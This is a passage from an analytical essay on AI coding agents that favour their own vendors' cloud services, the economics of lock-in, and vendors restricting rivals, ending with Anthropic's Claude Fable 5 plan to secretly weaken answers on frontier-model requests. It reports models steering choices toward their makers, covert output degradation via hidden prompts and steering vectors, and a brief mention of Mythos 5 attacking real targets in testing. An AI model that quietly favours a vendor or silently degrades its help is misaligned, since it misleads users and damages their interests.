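| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI, counted with Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI, counted with Microsoft | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
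| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |

In single requests, six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own vendor by a statistically significant margin. Two showed no clear bias, and two picked their own vendor significantly less often than the controls did. Amazon's two models had opposite biases. Nova 2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its programs and Amazon's in 11.8%.

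A significant bias can also be too small to matter commercially. Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM in 3.2% of its programs, compared with 0.2% for the controls, but it chose Google in 41.7%.

All seven affiliated models favoured their own vendor in agent runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest reversal. It used Google's services in 23.8% of its single programs, slightly less often than the controls did, but in 48.5% of the matching files when it worked as an agent.

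Catal and colleagues say that agent workflows amplify the bias. The Gemini models and Nova Pro did pick their own vendor much more often as agents, but GPT-5.4's rate for Microsoft and OpenAI services fell slightly, from 27.7% to 26.8%. Its measured bias grew only because the controls' average fell further, from 27.2% to 19.9%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the fall among the controls accounts for about seven points of the ten-point increase in measured bias.

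Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro chose their vendors' services more often when working as agents, and seeing the whole list of ten files at the start doesn't explain the increase. The team tested whether the list encourages a model to settle on one provider by having three models write all ten files in a single reply, without tools. Gemini used Google in 43.2% of the four main files, compared with 79.0% when it handled the same kind of request as an agent. Nova used Amazon in 23.3%, compared with 70.0% as an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate changed little. The experiment doesn't show what caused the increase in the other two models.

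The prompt and the harness also affected which vendor the models picked. In agent runs whose prompt listed the available services, the affiliated models in one test picked their own vendor 67.3% of the time when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. That 37-point difference is almost as large as the highest bias in the study. A vendor that controls the order of options in a harness could therefore change many choices without retraining the model. Replacing the OpenCode harness with one from OpenAI changed the small bias of Qwen 3.6 Plus from +3.3 to −0.9 points.

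### Whether the first choice spreads to later files

Four of the ten files in each project do jobs that don't depend on the first file's provider. In the messaging project, these files summarise results, check messages for unsafe content, translate text and store records. If the shop's agent puts its message queue on Google's cloud, it can still use another provider for translation.

Catal and colleagues measured how often later files used the model's own vendor when the first file had done so. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, with Google's services making up 90.3% of its choices in those later files. It had started with Google in 75.6% of its runs. GPT-5.4 Mini stayed with Microsoft or OpenAI 79.3% of the time, Nova Pro stayed with Amazon 66.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with Google 51.2% of the time. Qwen 3.6 Plus stayed with its own vendor 77.8% of the time, but that figure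 comes from only nine runs.

There are harmless reasons to stay with one provider. A single account and bill are convenient, and one provider may suit the whole project. The team ran three more experiments to separate these reasons from a preference for the vendor.

The researchers first compared each affiliated model with controls that had started the same project with the same provider. When that provider was Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with it 91.7% of the time and the controls 45.2%, a gap of 46.5 percentage points. The gap was the same for GPT-5.4 Mini, 32.8 points for Nova Pro and 30.2 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed barely more often than the controls. A good part of the persistence is therefore ordinary consistency, which unaffiliated models also show, but for four of the five models a large part goes beyond that. The comparison required projects that all the models had started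 with the same provider, and only 6 to 11 of the 40 combinations of scenario and prompt qualified for each model.

Next, the researchers set the first provider by supplying a finished first file. Three models kept that provider in later files 78.2% of the time when it was their own vendor and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor. When they switched providers, they chose their own vendor about three quarters of the time. This is the strongest of the three experiments because the models did not choose the starting provider.

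Finally, they hid the later tasks until the first file was done, so the agent couldn't plan the whole project around one provider. Persistence fell from 94.6% to 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 94.7% to 87.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but hardly changed for Nova Pro. Planning ahead explains some of Gemini's persistence but not most of it.

A company that accepts an agent's first suggestions may therefore end up using the same vendor in several unrelated parts of its software, each of which adds to its switching costs. VIBench didn't measure those costs, and nobody has followed real projects to see whether they grow this way.

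### What VIBench leaves open

The test counts OpenAI's and Microsoft's services as one ecosystem because the two companies are partners. In single requests, GPT-5.4 picked OpenAI's services 3.6 points more often than the controls did and Microsoft's Azure services 3.2 points less often, so the combined figure is close to zero. In agent runs, OpenAI's own services accounted for 15.0 points of GPT-5.4 Mini's 18.2-point bias. For GPT-5.4, they accounted for only 2.3 points, too small to tell apart from chance.

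VIBench includes no Anthropic model, so it gives no figure for Claude. All ten affiliated models are also older than their vendors' current best models, and the contrast between Amazon's two models shows that a newer model may not behave like its predecessor.

VIBench's prompts required the models to use an outside provider's hosted service. A real developer often leaves open whether to use a service at all, and an agent may write the feature itself. VIBench therefore measures which company's service the models choose when they have to use one, and its percentages don't apply to all generated code.

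Catal and colleagues also caution that their results show neither intent nor that the favoured services were worse.

### Tests of coding agents on the market

Several companies have tested finished products, some of them running newer models than those in VIBench. These tests are closer to everyday use, but none subtracts the choices of unaffiliated models as carefully as VIBench does. The companies that ran them also have a commercial interest in the subject. Amplifying, which published most of the tests, sells products that help makers of developer tools improve how agents find and use their software.

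Ong compared Codex and Claude Code and found that each agent recommended its own company's recent acquisition far more often than the other agent did. Unfamiliarity with the other company's product can't explain this, because Claude Code mentioned OpenAI's Statsig in 21 of 75 responses and Codex mentioned Anthropic's Bun in 22 of 30.

Still, the two agents differed by similar amounts in the same test on products that neither company owns. Codex recommended Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code close to users, in 49% of the relevant responses, and Claude Code did so in 9%. For text messages and push alerts, Claude Code recommended Twilio in 59% and Codex in 25%. Agents can evidently differ by 30 or 40 points for reasons other than ownership, so the 50-point gap for Bun is weaker evidence of self-favouring than it first appears. The 30 responses about Bun also come from only two projects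 and five phrasings of the question, each repeated three times.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Fable Actually Chooses*, tested Claude Fable 5 in July with 810 requests across four projects. The model most often chose to write the feature itself, in 21.4% of the 761 clear picks, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about a third of these cases, the model named a product that could replace its custom code later. When asked for a package manager, Fable 5 chose the independent tool pnpm in 30 of 45 responses, although Bun, which Anthropic owns, can also install packages. This result covers only one category and doesn't test Bun's main use, but it doesn't fit a general preference for products Anthropic owns.

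The largest test of this kind is Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (September 2026). Armature sells services to companies that want coding agents to pick their products, and it discloses this at the top of the study. Armature ran 16,893 sessions with three agents, using 75 invented projects and 1,163 versions of the requests, and published results from the 5,292 sessions it judged valid and ready. A separate model played the user, answering the agent's questions and approving its first recommendation. Another copy of that model decided which sessions were valid and which product the agent had chosen.

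Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all picked the same product in only 42% of the matched comparisons. For voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations), Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Codex's choice of its own vendor's product is consistent with self-favouring, but this is one category, and OpenAI's product may well suit the job.

Armature also found that agents leaned towards building a feature themselves when the simulated user asked for it straight away and allowed no questions. Market leaders and the big cloud platforms' own tools were less dominant when the agents could recommend something first. In file storage, for example, agents sometimes chose Cloudflare's R2 where they had previously always used Amazon's S3. An agent that works unsupervised may therefore favour the big platforms more than one that discusses its plans.

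The clearest product-level case is OpenAI's Dots agent. In October, Amplifying (2026) reported that Dots defaults to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare, when it builds apps. Given the same request, Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, while a competing agent, Muse, built apps on the local machine and tried to make them publicly accessible from there. The customer's app ends up on OpenAI's platform whatever the reason for the default, but if OpenAI gave Dots a built-in way to publish, the default is a product feature and only weak evidence of the model's own preferences.

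### Popularity and training data

Popularity is the simplest explanation for provider bias and accounts for a lot of it. Twist and colleagues tested eight models on 525 tasks, and each model used between 32 and 39 different Python libraries, although thousands are in wide use. The models used the data library pandas, first released in 2010, in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions whose following was growing twice as fast. For web servers, they chose Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

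The models' code also often differed from their recommendations. Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best programming languages for each of five projects, then compared the rankings with the code the models wrote. The top recommendation matched the most-used language in only 7 of 40 cases. A customer who asks a model to recommend a service may therefore learn little about which one it will use in code.

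Favouring the popular option can still be sensible, because models are more likely to write working code with it. Gu and colleagues describe this difference in reliability as a productivity tax on niche alternatives.

Market share is a poor predictor of which services models choose. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the cloud hosting code written by the seven models they tested, Amazon's share was above 30% and Azure's was 2%. Azure may have fewer public code examples than its sales would suggest, since many of its customers are large organisations that don't publish their code, though nobody has checked this against training data. Twist and colleagues similarly found that models used Python far more than its share of public code would predict. The researchers suspect that model developers favour Python when selecting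 training data or in later training.

Popularity also can't easily explain the bias that remains in VIBench, because the controls learned from much the same public web. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included high-quality examples of its own services in Gemini's training data, "inadvertently or intentionally". This could easily be inadvertent, since a company has its own documentation at hand, has the right to use it and employs engineers who write practice tasks with the tools they know. But if this alone explained the bias, models from the same vendor should be biased in the same direction, and in single requests Google's two models and Amazon's two models weren't.

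### Documentation and missing requirements

Agents use web searches as well as what they learned in training. Armature found that Codex searched the web in 94% of its sessions and Cursor in about two thirds. Claude Code did so in about 30%, rising to around 80% for newer kinds of product. A provider's current documentation and prices can therefore affect the choice directly. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a summary of Armature's data by another software company, reports that agents regularly chose Postmark over the email service Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept data for only one day.

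The same summary shows that agents don't necessarily pick a service because it is well known. They mentioned PayPal in 139 sessions but never picked it. When they picked a payment service, they chose Stripe nine times out of ten.

Brand seems to matter most when the model has no other information to base its choice on. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports experiments in which models almost always recommended well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical. When the products differed in quality, the brand's dominance disappeared, and product features explained 82% of the variation in the results. Most of the coding tests use requests that don't specify a budget, expected traffic or existing provider, which are the conditions in which a default preference matters most. The shop owner who asks only for "a message queue" creates the same conditions. A developer who states the requirements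 would probably see less bias, but VIBench didn't test this.

### Later training and the model's identity

A model's preferences can also shift after the initial training. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from running shoes to cloud providers. In 26 categories, the brand the models recommended most often differed from the one they gave most often when asked to name any brand. Among browsers, they most often named Chrome but recommended Firefox.

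Parikh looked for the cause in three openly published models, each saved after every stage of training. The shift came mainly from preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. That stage raised the recommended brand's share by 11 to 24 points. Yet in one model's 260,000 training pairs, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times. That model had apparently learned a general preference from the examples and applied it to brands they hardly mentioned.

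Other AI models had made or judged many of these examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the judge for one of the three models, and preference training moved that model's picks about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The match is approximate because Parikh tested the current GPT-4o, which differs slightly from the version used as the judge. If the effect carries over to code, a vendor that uses its own model as a judge could strengthen a preference for its own services without anyone writing a rule. A competitor's model trained with the same judge could acquire that preference too.

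Parikh also found that models favoured their own company's products in only one category, AI assistants. When asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

A possible reason for the exception is that a model can often identify the company that made it, or its system prompt names the company. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested what happens when that information changes. Models given their true identity associated their own company with positive words more strongly than they did its competitors. When they were given a false identity, the preference switched to the other company. It even extended to a fictional company that had supposedly trained a fictional model, a preference that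 training data can't have produced. However, these experiments measured word associations, and nobody has shown that changing a model's stated identity changes which cloud service it uses in the code it writes.

### Deliberate tuning

No published evidence shows that a vendor trained a model to favour its own services in code. The results also seem less consistent than a deliberate policy would produce. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite chose Amazon 13.8 points less often than unaffiliated models did, which would be unlikely if Amazon were trying to steer customers to its cloud. Google's models also recommend Google's own search engine and browser at low rates.

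This evidence can't rule out deliberate tuning in a particular model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, because vendors rarely disclose their training data or which answers they reward. Rewards that slightly favored the vendor's services would produce the same numbers as an unintended bias from the documentation in the training data. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need training records or a comparison of the same model before and after each training stage, like the one Parikh made with open models.

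A company's decisions are easier to see in the product around the model than in the model itself. Anthropic openly ships reference material for its own services with Claude Code, and OpenAI's Dots publishes to OpenAI's platform. A vendor that wants to promote its services has little need to alter the model secretly when it can make those services the agent's default.

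## How a default choice becomes lock-in

A default is worth little to a vendor if customers can drop it whenever they like. Since the 1980s, economists have studied what keeps customers from switching, mostly in markets such as banking and air travel, and their models apply to cloud services with few changes.

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise when a customer who changes sellers would have to repeat an investment made in the first one, such as doing the paperwork to open a bank account or learning to use software. Some of these costs are artificial, such as the penalty a frequent-flyer scheme imposes on passengers who spread their flights over several airlines. Switching costs can also be much larger than the price of the product. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, cites a study in which installing a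 company-wide business system cost eleven times as much as the software.

### A bargain first, a higher price later

The standard model has two periods and two identical sellers. Serving a customer costs a seller *c* in each period, and changing sellers costs the customer *s*. The discount factor *d*, a little below 1, is the value today of a dollar received next period.

The model is easiest to solve from the end. In the second period a competitor can't go below its own cost, *c*, and the customer would have to pay *s* on top to reach it. The current seller can therefore charge just under *c* + *s*. That makes the customer worth *s* in profit next period, or *ds* today, and in the first period the sellers bid against each other until they have given all of this away:

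$$p_1 = c - ds, \qquad p_2 = c + s$$

If *c* is $1,000, *s* is $400 and *d* is 0.9, the customer pays $640 in the first period and $1,400 in the second. In today's money, the total is 640 + 0.9 × 1,400, or $1,900, the same as if switching were free, because the low first price offsets the later overcharge. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) gives the version without discounting, where the prices are *c* − *s* and *c* + *s*.

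This result assumes that sellers can't commit to future prices but can charge new and old customers differently. It also assumes that the customer buys one unit per period, values it at more than *c* + *s*, and knows the quality of every product before buying any. Farrell and Klemperer show that the result fails easily. For example, very low opening prices attract people who leave when the offer ends, so sellers may spend the expected profit on advertising instead. If a seller has to charge everyone the same price, it must balance exploiting old customers against attracting new ones, and the resulting price is usually higher than it would be without switching costs.

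Farrell and Klemperer conclude, mainly from theory, that switching costs more often raise prices than lower them. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. In some later models with no final period, switching costs can lower prices where competition is already strong.

Two periods also exaggerate the later price. In a market that goes on indefinitely, a competitor can offer the customer a discount of *s* at any time, so the current seller can't add the whole of *s* to every bill. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, work this out for internet providers. With a monthly interest rate *r*, the regular price is

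$$p = c + \frac{r}{1+r}\,s$$

The monthly markup a vendor can charge is roughly one month's interest on the customer's switching cost. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the vendor can add about $594 to the monthly bill of a customer who would have to spend $60,000 to leave.

Farrell and Klemperer note that a seller can exploit locked-in customers with low quality just as well as with high prices, and future quality is harder to write into a contract than future prices. This gives an AI vendor a commercial reason, unrelated to harming rivals, to let its service get worse.

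### When nobody compared the offers

In the model, a short-sighted buyer does as well as a careful one, provided the buyer can see the sellers' offers. Because the sellers look ahead, the buyer can get the bargain just by taking the cheapest first offer.

The developer who asked for "a message queue" didn't compare vendors. The agent picked a service, the code passed its tests, and the developer accepted it. If the chosen vendor didn't have to bid for the shop's business, the shop may pay $1,000 in the first period instead of $640, and then $1,400 in the second, as every customer does. In today's money it has paid $2,260, which is $360 more than a customer who compared vendors. The $360 is *ds*, the discount the vendor would have offered if it had to compete. An agent's default is therefore more valuable to a vendor than an advertisement, because an advertisement shows the buyer that there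 is a choice.

There are two reasons to think the loss is often smaller. Cloud companies mostly publish one price list for everybody, so customers who shop around protect those who don't. An agent can also read a price list faster than a busy developer, and some already do. Agents in Armature's study, for example, passed over Mailgun because of the limits of its free plan. An agent comparing offers for the customer would restore the bidding that the model depends on, provided it didn't favour any vendor.

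The switching cost also grows after the first choice. In the lecture notes *Managing Lock-In*, Varian (1998) advises buyers to bargain before they are locked in, keep a second supplier, prefer open systems and watch for "creeping lock-in". When an agent chooses the vendor, the buyer may never get a chance to bargain. In VIBench, agents that started with their own vendor often stayed with it in later, unrelated files, none of which looks like a purchasing decision.

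Something similar can happen to a whole market. Klemperer describes how, when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, early adopters have too much influence over what everyone uses later. Today's agents could have that influence over cloud services, through the same feedback that Gu and colleagues describe for programming languages.

### Whether coding agents make it cheap to leave

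AI could weaken lock-in by lowering the cost of switching. Suppose a different queue would save the shop $1,000 a month but cost $60,000 to move to. The move would pay for itself after 60 months, or about 92 if the company counts interest at 1% a month. A company sure of needing the queue for ten years would still gain by moving, but few small companies can be sure of that. If coding agents cut the cost to $6,000, the move would pay for itself in six months.

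Lower switching costs would help even customers who never switch, because their vendor couldn't charge them as high a markup. In Shapiro and Varian's formula, cutting the cost of a move to $6,000 lowers the markup from $594 a month to about $59.

A tenfold cut is realistic for some kinds of code. Airbnb reported in 2025 that language models had helped it convert nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half by hand. Google engineers who used a model in 39 internal code migrations estimated that it cut the time by about half. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but neither company had to move its code or live data from one supplier to another.

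Suppose $40,000 of the shop's $60,000 goes on rewriting and testing code, and the other $20,000 on moving stored messages, running two queues side by side for a while and retraining staff. If agents cut only the coding cost tenfold, the total falls to $24,000 and the move pays for itself in 24 months instead of 60. Most of the remaining bill is then for work that agents don't touch. The shop also still risks losing orders on the day it changes over.

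Open interfaces also make it easier to switch suppliers. Cloudflare's R2 storage accepts most of the commands written for Amazon's S3, so a program can often move between them with a new address and new keys. Message queues have a shared standard, AMQP, which several suppliers support, though Amazon's main queue service uses its own interface. Telling the agent to use the open standard on the first day takes almost no extra work, but the developer has to know there is a decision to make.

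A coding tool is easier to leave than the systems it builds, because the customer keeps the project's files. Model-neutral harnesses such as OpenCode and Pi let a team change models while keeping its working habits. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Choosing a vendor-neutral AI coding harness* (2026), many developers have moved from asking whether to use an agent to asking which harness to choose. Koenigstein (2026), in *Choose Your Coding Harness by What You Need to Control*, gives more weight to control than to who built the tool.

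*Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some companies have bypassed both Cursor and Claude Code with open-source harnesses and cut their AI coding bills by up to 97%. That figure is a best case, and presumably comes mostly from using cheaper models. Still, the report shows that dissatisfied customers can leave a coding tool within months. There is no comparable evidence of companies leaving their cloud suppliers that quickly.

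### Subscriptions tied to one harness

A vendor can restore some of the switching cost through its prices. Anthropic sells Claude mainly by flat-rate subscription or through its API (the interface that other programs call), where customers pay for what they use. Until April 2026, many people used a subscription to run OpenClaw, an open-source tool for agents that work around the clock.

On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions in third-party tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that they could still use Claude in those tools, but only through the API or a pay-as-you-go add-on. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. The Next Web (2026) put the cost increase for some users at up to 50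 times, which would turn a $20 plan into $1,000 a month. OpenClaw's creator Peter Steinberger, whom Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had hired in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

The cost argument is serious because a flat price is unsustainable when customers run agents day and night. But a cap on total use would address that in any harness, and Anthropic already had caps. Tying the flat rate to its own tools also makes those tools harder to leave, whatever the company's reason. Farrell and Klemperer class such loyalty discounts as pecuniary switching costs. Customers face no technical barrier to leaving, but they lose the discount if they do.

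It has been hard to follow how strictly the rule applies. In June, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) announced that a further planned change was paused and that use through third-party apps still counted against plan limits. Yet in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), an angry post by a developer who preferred OpenCode, reproduced a warning in Pi that use outside Anthropic's harness was billed separately, by the token. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or routing requests through their users' plans. Since October, some of the more expensive plans have included monthly API credits, which reduce the extra cost of using another harness.

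### Contracts that exclude competitors

A vendor's contract can also create the opposite problem by forcing out a customer that wants to stay. Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* recorded them in May 2026, forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service" without approval. The ban includes training competing models. An earlier version of the terms, archived by Anthropic, has nearly the same wording.

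The terms don't define a competing product, as ConductAtlas points out. A start-up that sells a code-review tool built with Claude could become a competitor without changing anything, if Anthropic launches a code-review tool of its own.

OpenAI's clause is narrower. Its services agreement and *Business terms* bar customers from using the model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. Under that wording, a company may use OpenAI's model to write a competing app but may not train a competing model on its answers.

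### Why Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf was a start-up that sold an AI coding tool, and the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company for $3 billion.

Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main one was the reports of OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, replied that the company had wanted to pay for full capacity and that Anthropic had refused, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

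Even if the shortage was real, it doesn't explain why Windsurf in particular went without. The American Bazaar noted that three competing tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have the new Claude 4 models on launch day, while Windsurf didn't. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) observed that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as outsiders knew. Anthropic had cut Windsurf off over its expected sale to OpenAI, but that deal collapsed the following month, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead.

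Windsurf wasn't tied to one model, so the damage was much smaller than it would have been for a tool built on Claude alone. It found other suppliers of computing power for the older Claude models, offered its users models from other vendors, and let them connect to Claude with their own Anthropic accounts.

On 1 August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API after finding that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic said this directly violated its terms. OpenAI replied that it was only comparing Claude with its own models, that everyone in the industry does this, and that it helps safety. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI also called the decision disappointing.

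The two companies were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic objected to engineers using Claude Code in their work on a competing model. It didn't object to comparisons, and said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Neither company's public statements settle whether the engineers used Claude Code to work on the model or only ran tests.

Both cases reach the highest level on the evidence ladder, but only for the claim that a vendor deliberately restricted a competitor's access and cited competition as a reason. Anthropic restricted access openly, and nobody accused it of sending either company worse code. Customers who are openly cut off can start looking for a replacement the same day, which they can't do when a service quietly gets worse.

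### What competition law covers

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The court relied on Google's dominance in search and the way it demoted competitors, and did not make self-favouring illegal in itself. The Digital Markets Act is stricter with very large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, and bars them from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. This rule is hard to apply to a coding agent, because an agent that writes code for one vendor's queue service hasn't shown the user a ranking.

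Regulators can also intervene in disputes over access. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that names ChatGPT-6 as its writer, reports that the Commission ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp on the earlier terms. The order was an interim measure, and the final decision on the merits was still to come.

US law has no general rule against favouring one's own products. The main statute on monopolies, Section 2 of the Sherman Act, applies only to companies that have monopoly power or come dangerously close to it, and courts rarely force a company to supply its competitors. Anthropic had several strong competitors in 2025, so Windsurf would have had difficulty winning such a case. A deception claim would probably be stronger. The FTC's settlement with Intel over its compiler, for example, required disclosure but not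 equal treatment of rival chips. A vendor that tuned its agent to favour certain services while telling customers it chose neutrally would be taking a similar risk.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers leave. A contract can't demand more than two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that. Providers must let customers take their data with them, and from 12 January 2027 they may no longer charge for the switch at all. This helps the shop with expenses that coding agents don't affect, such as the fees for moving data out. The Act doesn't fund rewriting the code that calls the old queue, and it applies only once a customer has decided to leave.

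### What vendors tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that limit how far their models may favour the company that made them. OpenAI's Model Spec lists revenue and upselling for OpenAI among the goals a model must not pursue for their own sake. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets the model weigh legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct might cause the company. It otherwise tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps people, and to judge Anthropic's products as candidly as anyone else's.

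Both companies' published rules forbid the behaviour that VIBench measures. But a model can favour its vendor without aiming to, simply because its training made it more likely to choose certain services. GPT-5.4 Mini favoured OpenAI's own services in VIBench's agent runs despite OpenAI's rule. The rules still let outsiders treat a measured bias as a broken promise, even if nobody planned it. However, they don't cover the company's decisions about the product around the model. Even if Claude followed its constitution perfectly, its subscription would still cost more to use in another company's harness.

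## When the customer is a rival: the Claude Fable 5 restrictions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction on helping customers build advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the customer. By contrast, Windsurf and OpenAI could see that Anthropic had cut them off in 2025. After an outcry, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days but kept the restriction. This is the best-documented case of a vendor planning silent degradation, largely because Anthropic published the plan itself.

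Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, the model whose attacks on real targets during testing came to light later that summer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, the two have the same weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra filters and released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

### What Anthropic announced

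The plan took up three paragraphs in section 1.5 of the card. Anthropic has since rewritten them, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, reproduces the original text in full. The programmer Willison (2026) copied much of the original text the same day.

The restriction covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were software that runs a model's initial training, systems that spread training over many machines, and machine learning chip design.

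Anthropic also named some of the methods it would use. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the vendor adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Section 1.5 gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic expected little other effect on the model's behaviour and promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

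Fable 5's filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation passed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The customer got that model's normal answer and could look up how well it did on published tests. According to the card, the silent plan would not have switched to a weaker model. The customer would have received an answer of unknown quality labeled as Fable 5's.

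The subject of a request triggered the limits. A rival AI company asking for the online shop's message queue would have got a normal queue, while a university group asking for a training pipeline might have got a weakened one. Anthropic's plan was therefore narrower than giving a known competitor worse code for every task.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected could be much higher for those organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, 30% of their requests would get a deliberately weaker answer. AI developers probably use Claude more than the average customer, and if they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%.

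Few customers would have found the plan on their own. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the statement as "tucked away" on page 13 of the card. Anthropic's launch post listed the three visible filters and promised to tell users whenever one acted, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the post left out the fourth. Anyone who read only the post would have concluded that every restriction was visible. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had written in its account of the Claude Code problems that it never intentionally degraded its models.

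### The reversal

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics who rarely agree with each other, including open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, feared that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI side of their work.

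Not everyone joined in. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, focused on how well the model performed rather than on the restriction. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the release but thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

"We made the wrong tradeoff," an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces a longer statement from Anthropic's developer account that gave the company's reasons. Users can probe a visible filter to find out what it catches, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible filter more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake). The company promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and warned of more false positives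 until it improved the filter.

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 now takes over and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer automatically. The revised section no longer contains the 0.03% estimate or the remark that recent models can speed up their own development, but it still covers the same three examples of frontier work.

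Anthropic didn't estimate how much false positives would rise, and the evidence from users is anecdotal. Mowshowitz guessed that all the filters together caught about 5% of ordinary queries, and found that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss its own system card. A commenter on the essay about silent safeguards reported that they were switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough, they said, that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification. One comment is thin evidence, but it supports the critics' main fear that customers can't recognise a weaker answer by looking at it.

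### Whether to hold back help from rivals

Anthropic had decided both to restrict help with frontier development and to hide the restriction. A good reason for restricting help isn't necessarily a reason for hiding the restriction.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the restrictions was safety. The card quotes the company's February 2026 Risk Report, in which it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose systems would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". If a strong model helps a careless developer catch up sooner, a vendor can reduce the danger by withholding that help.

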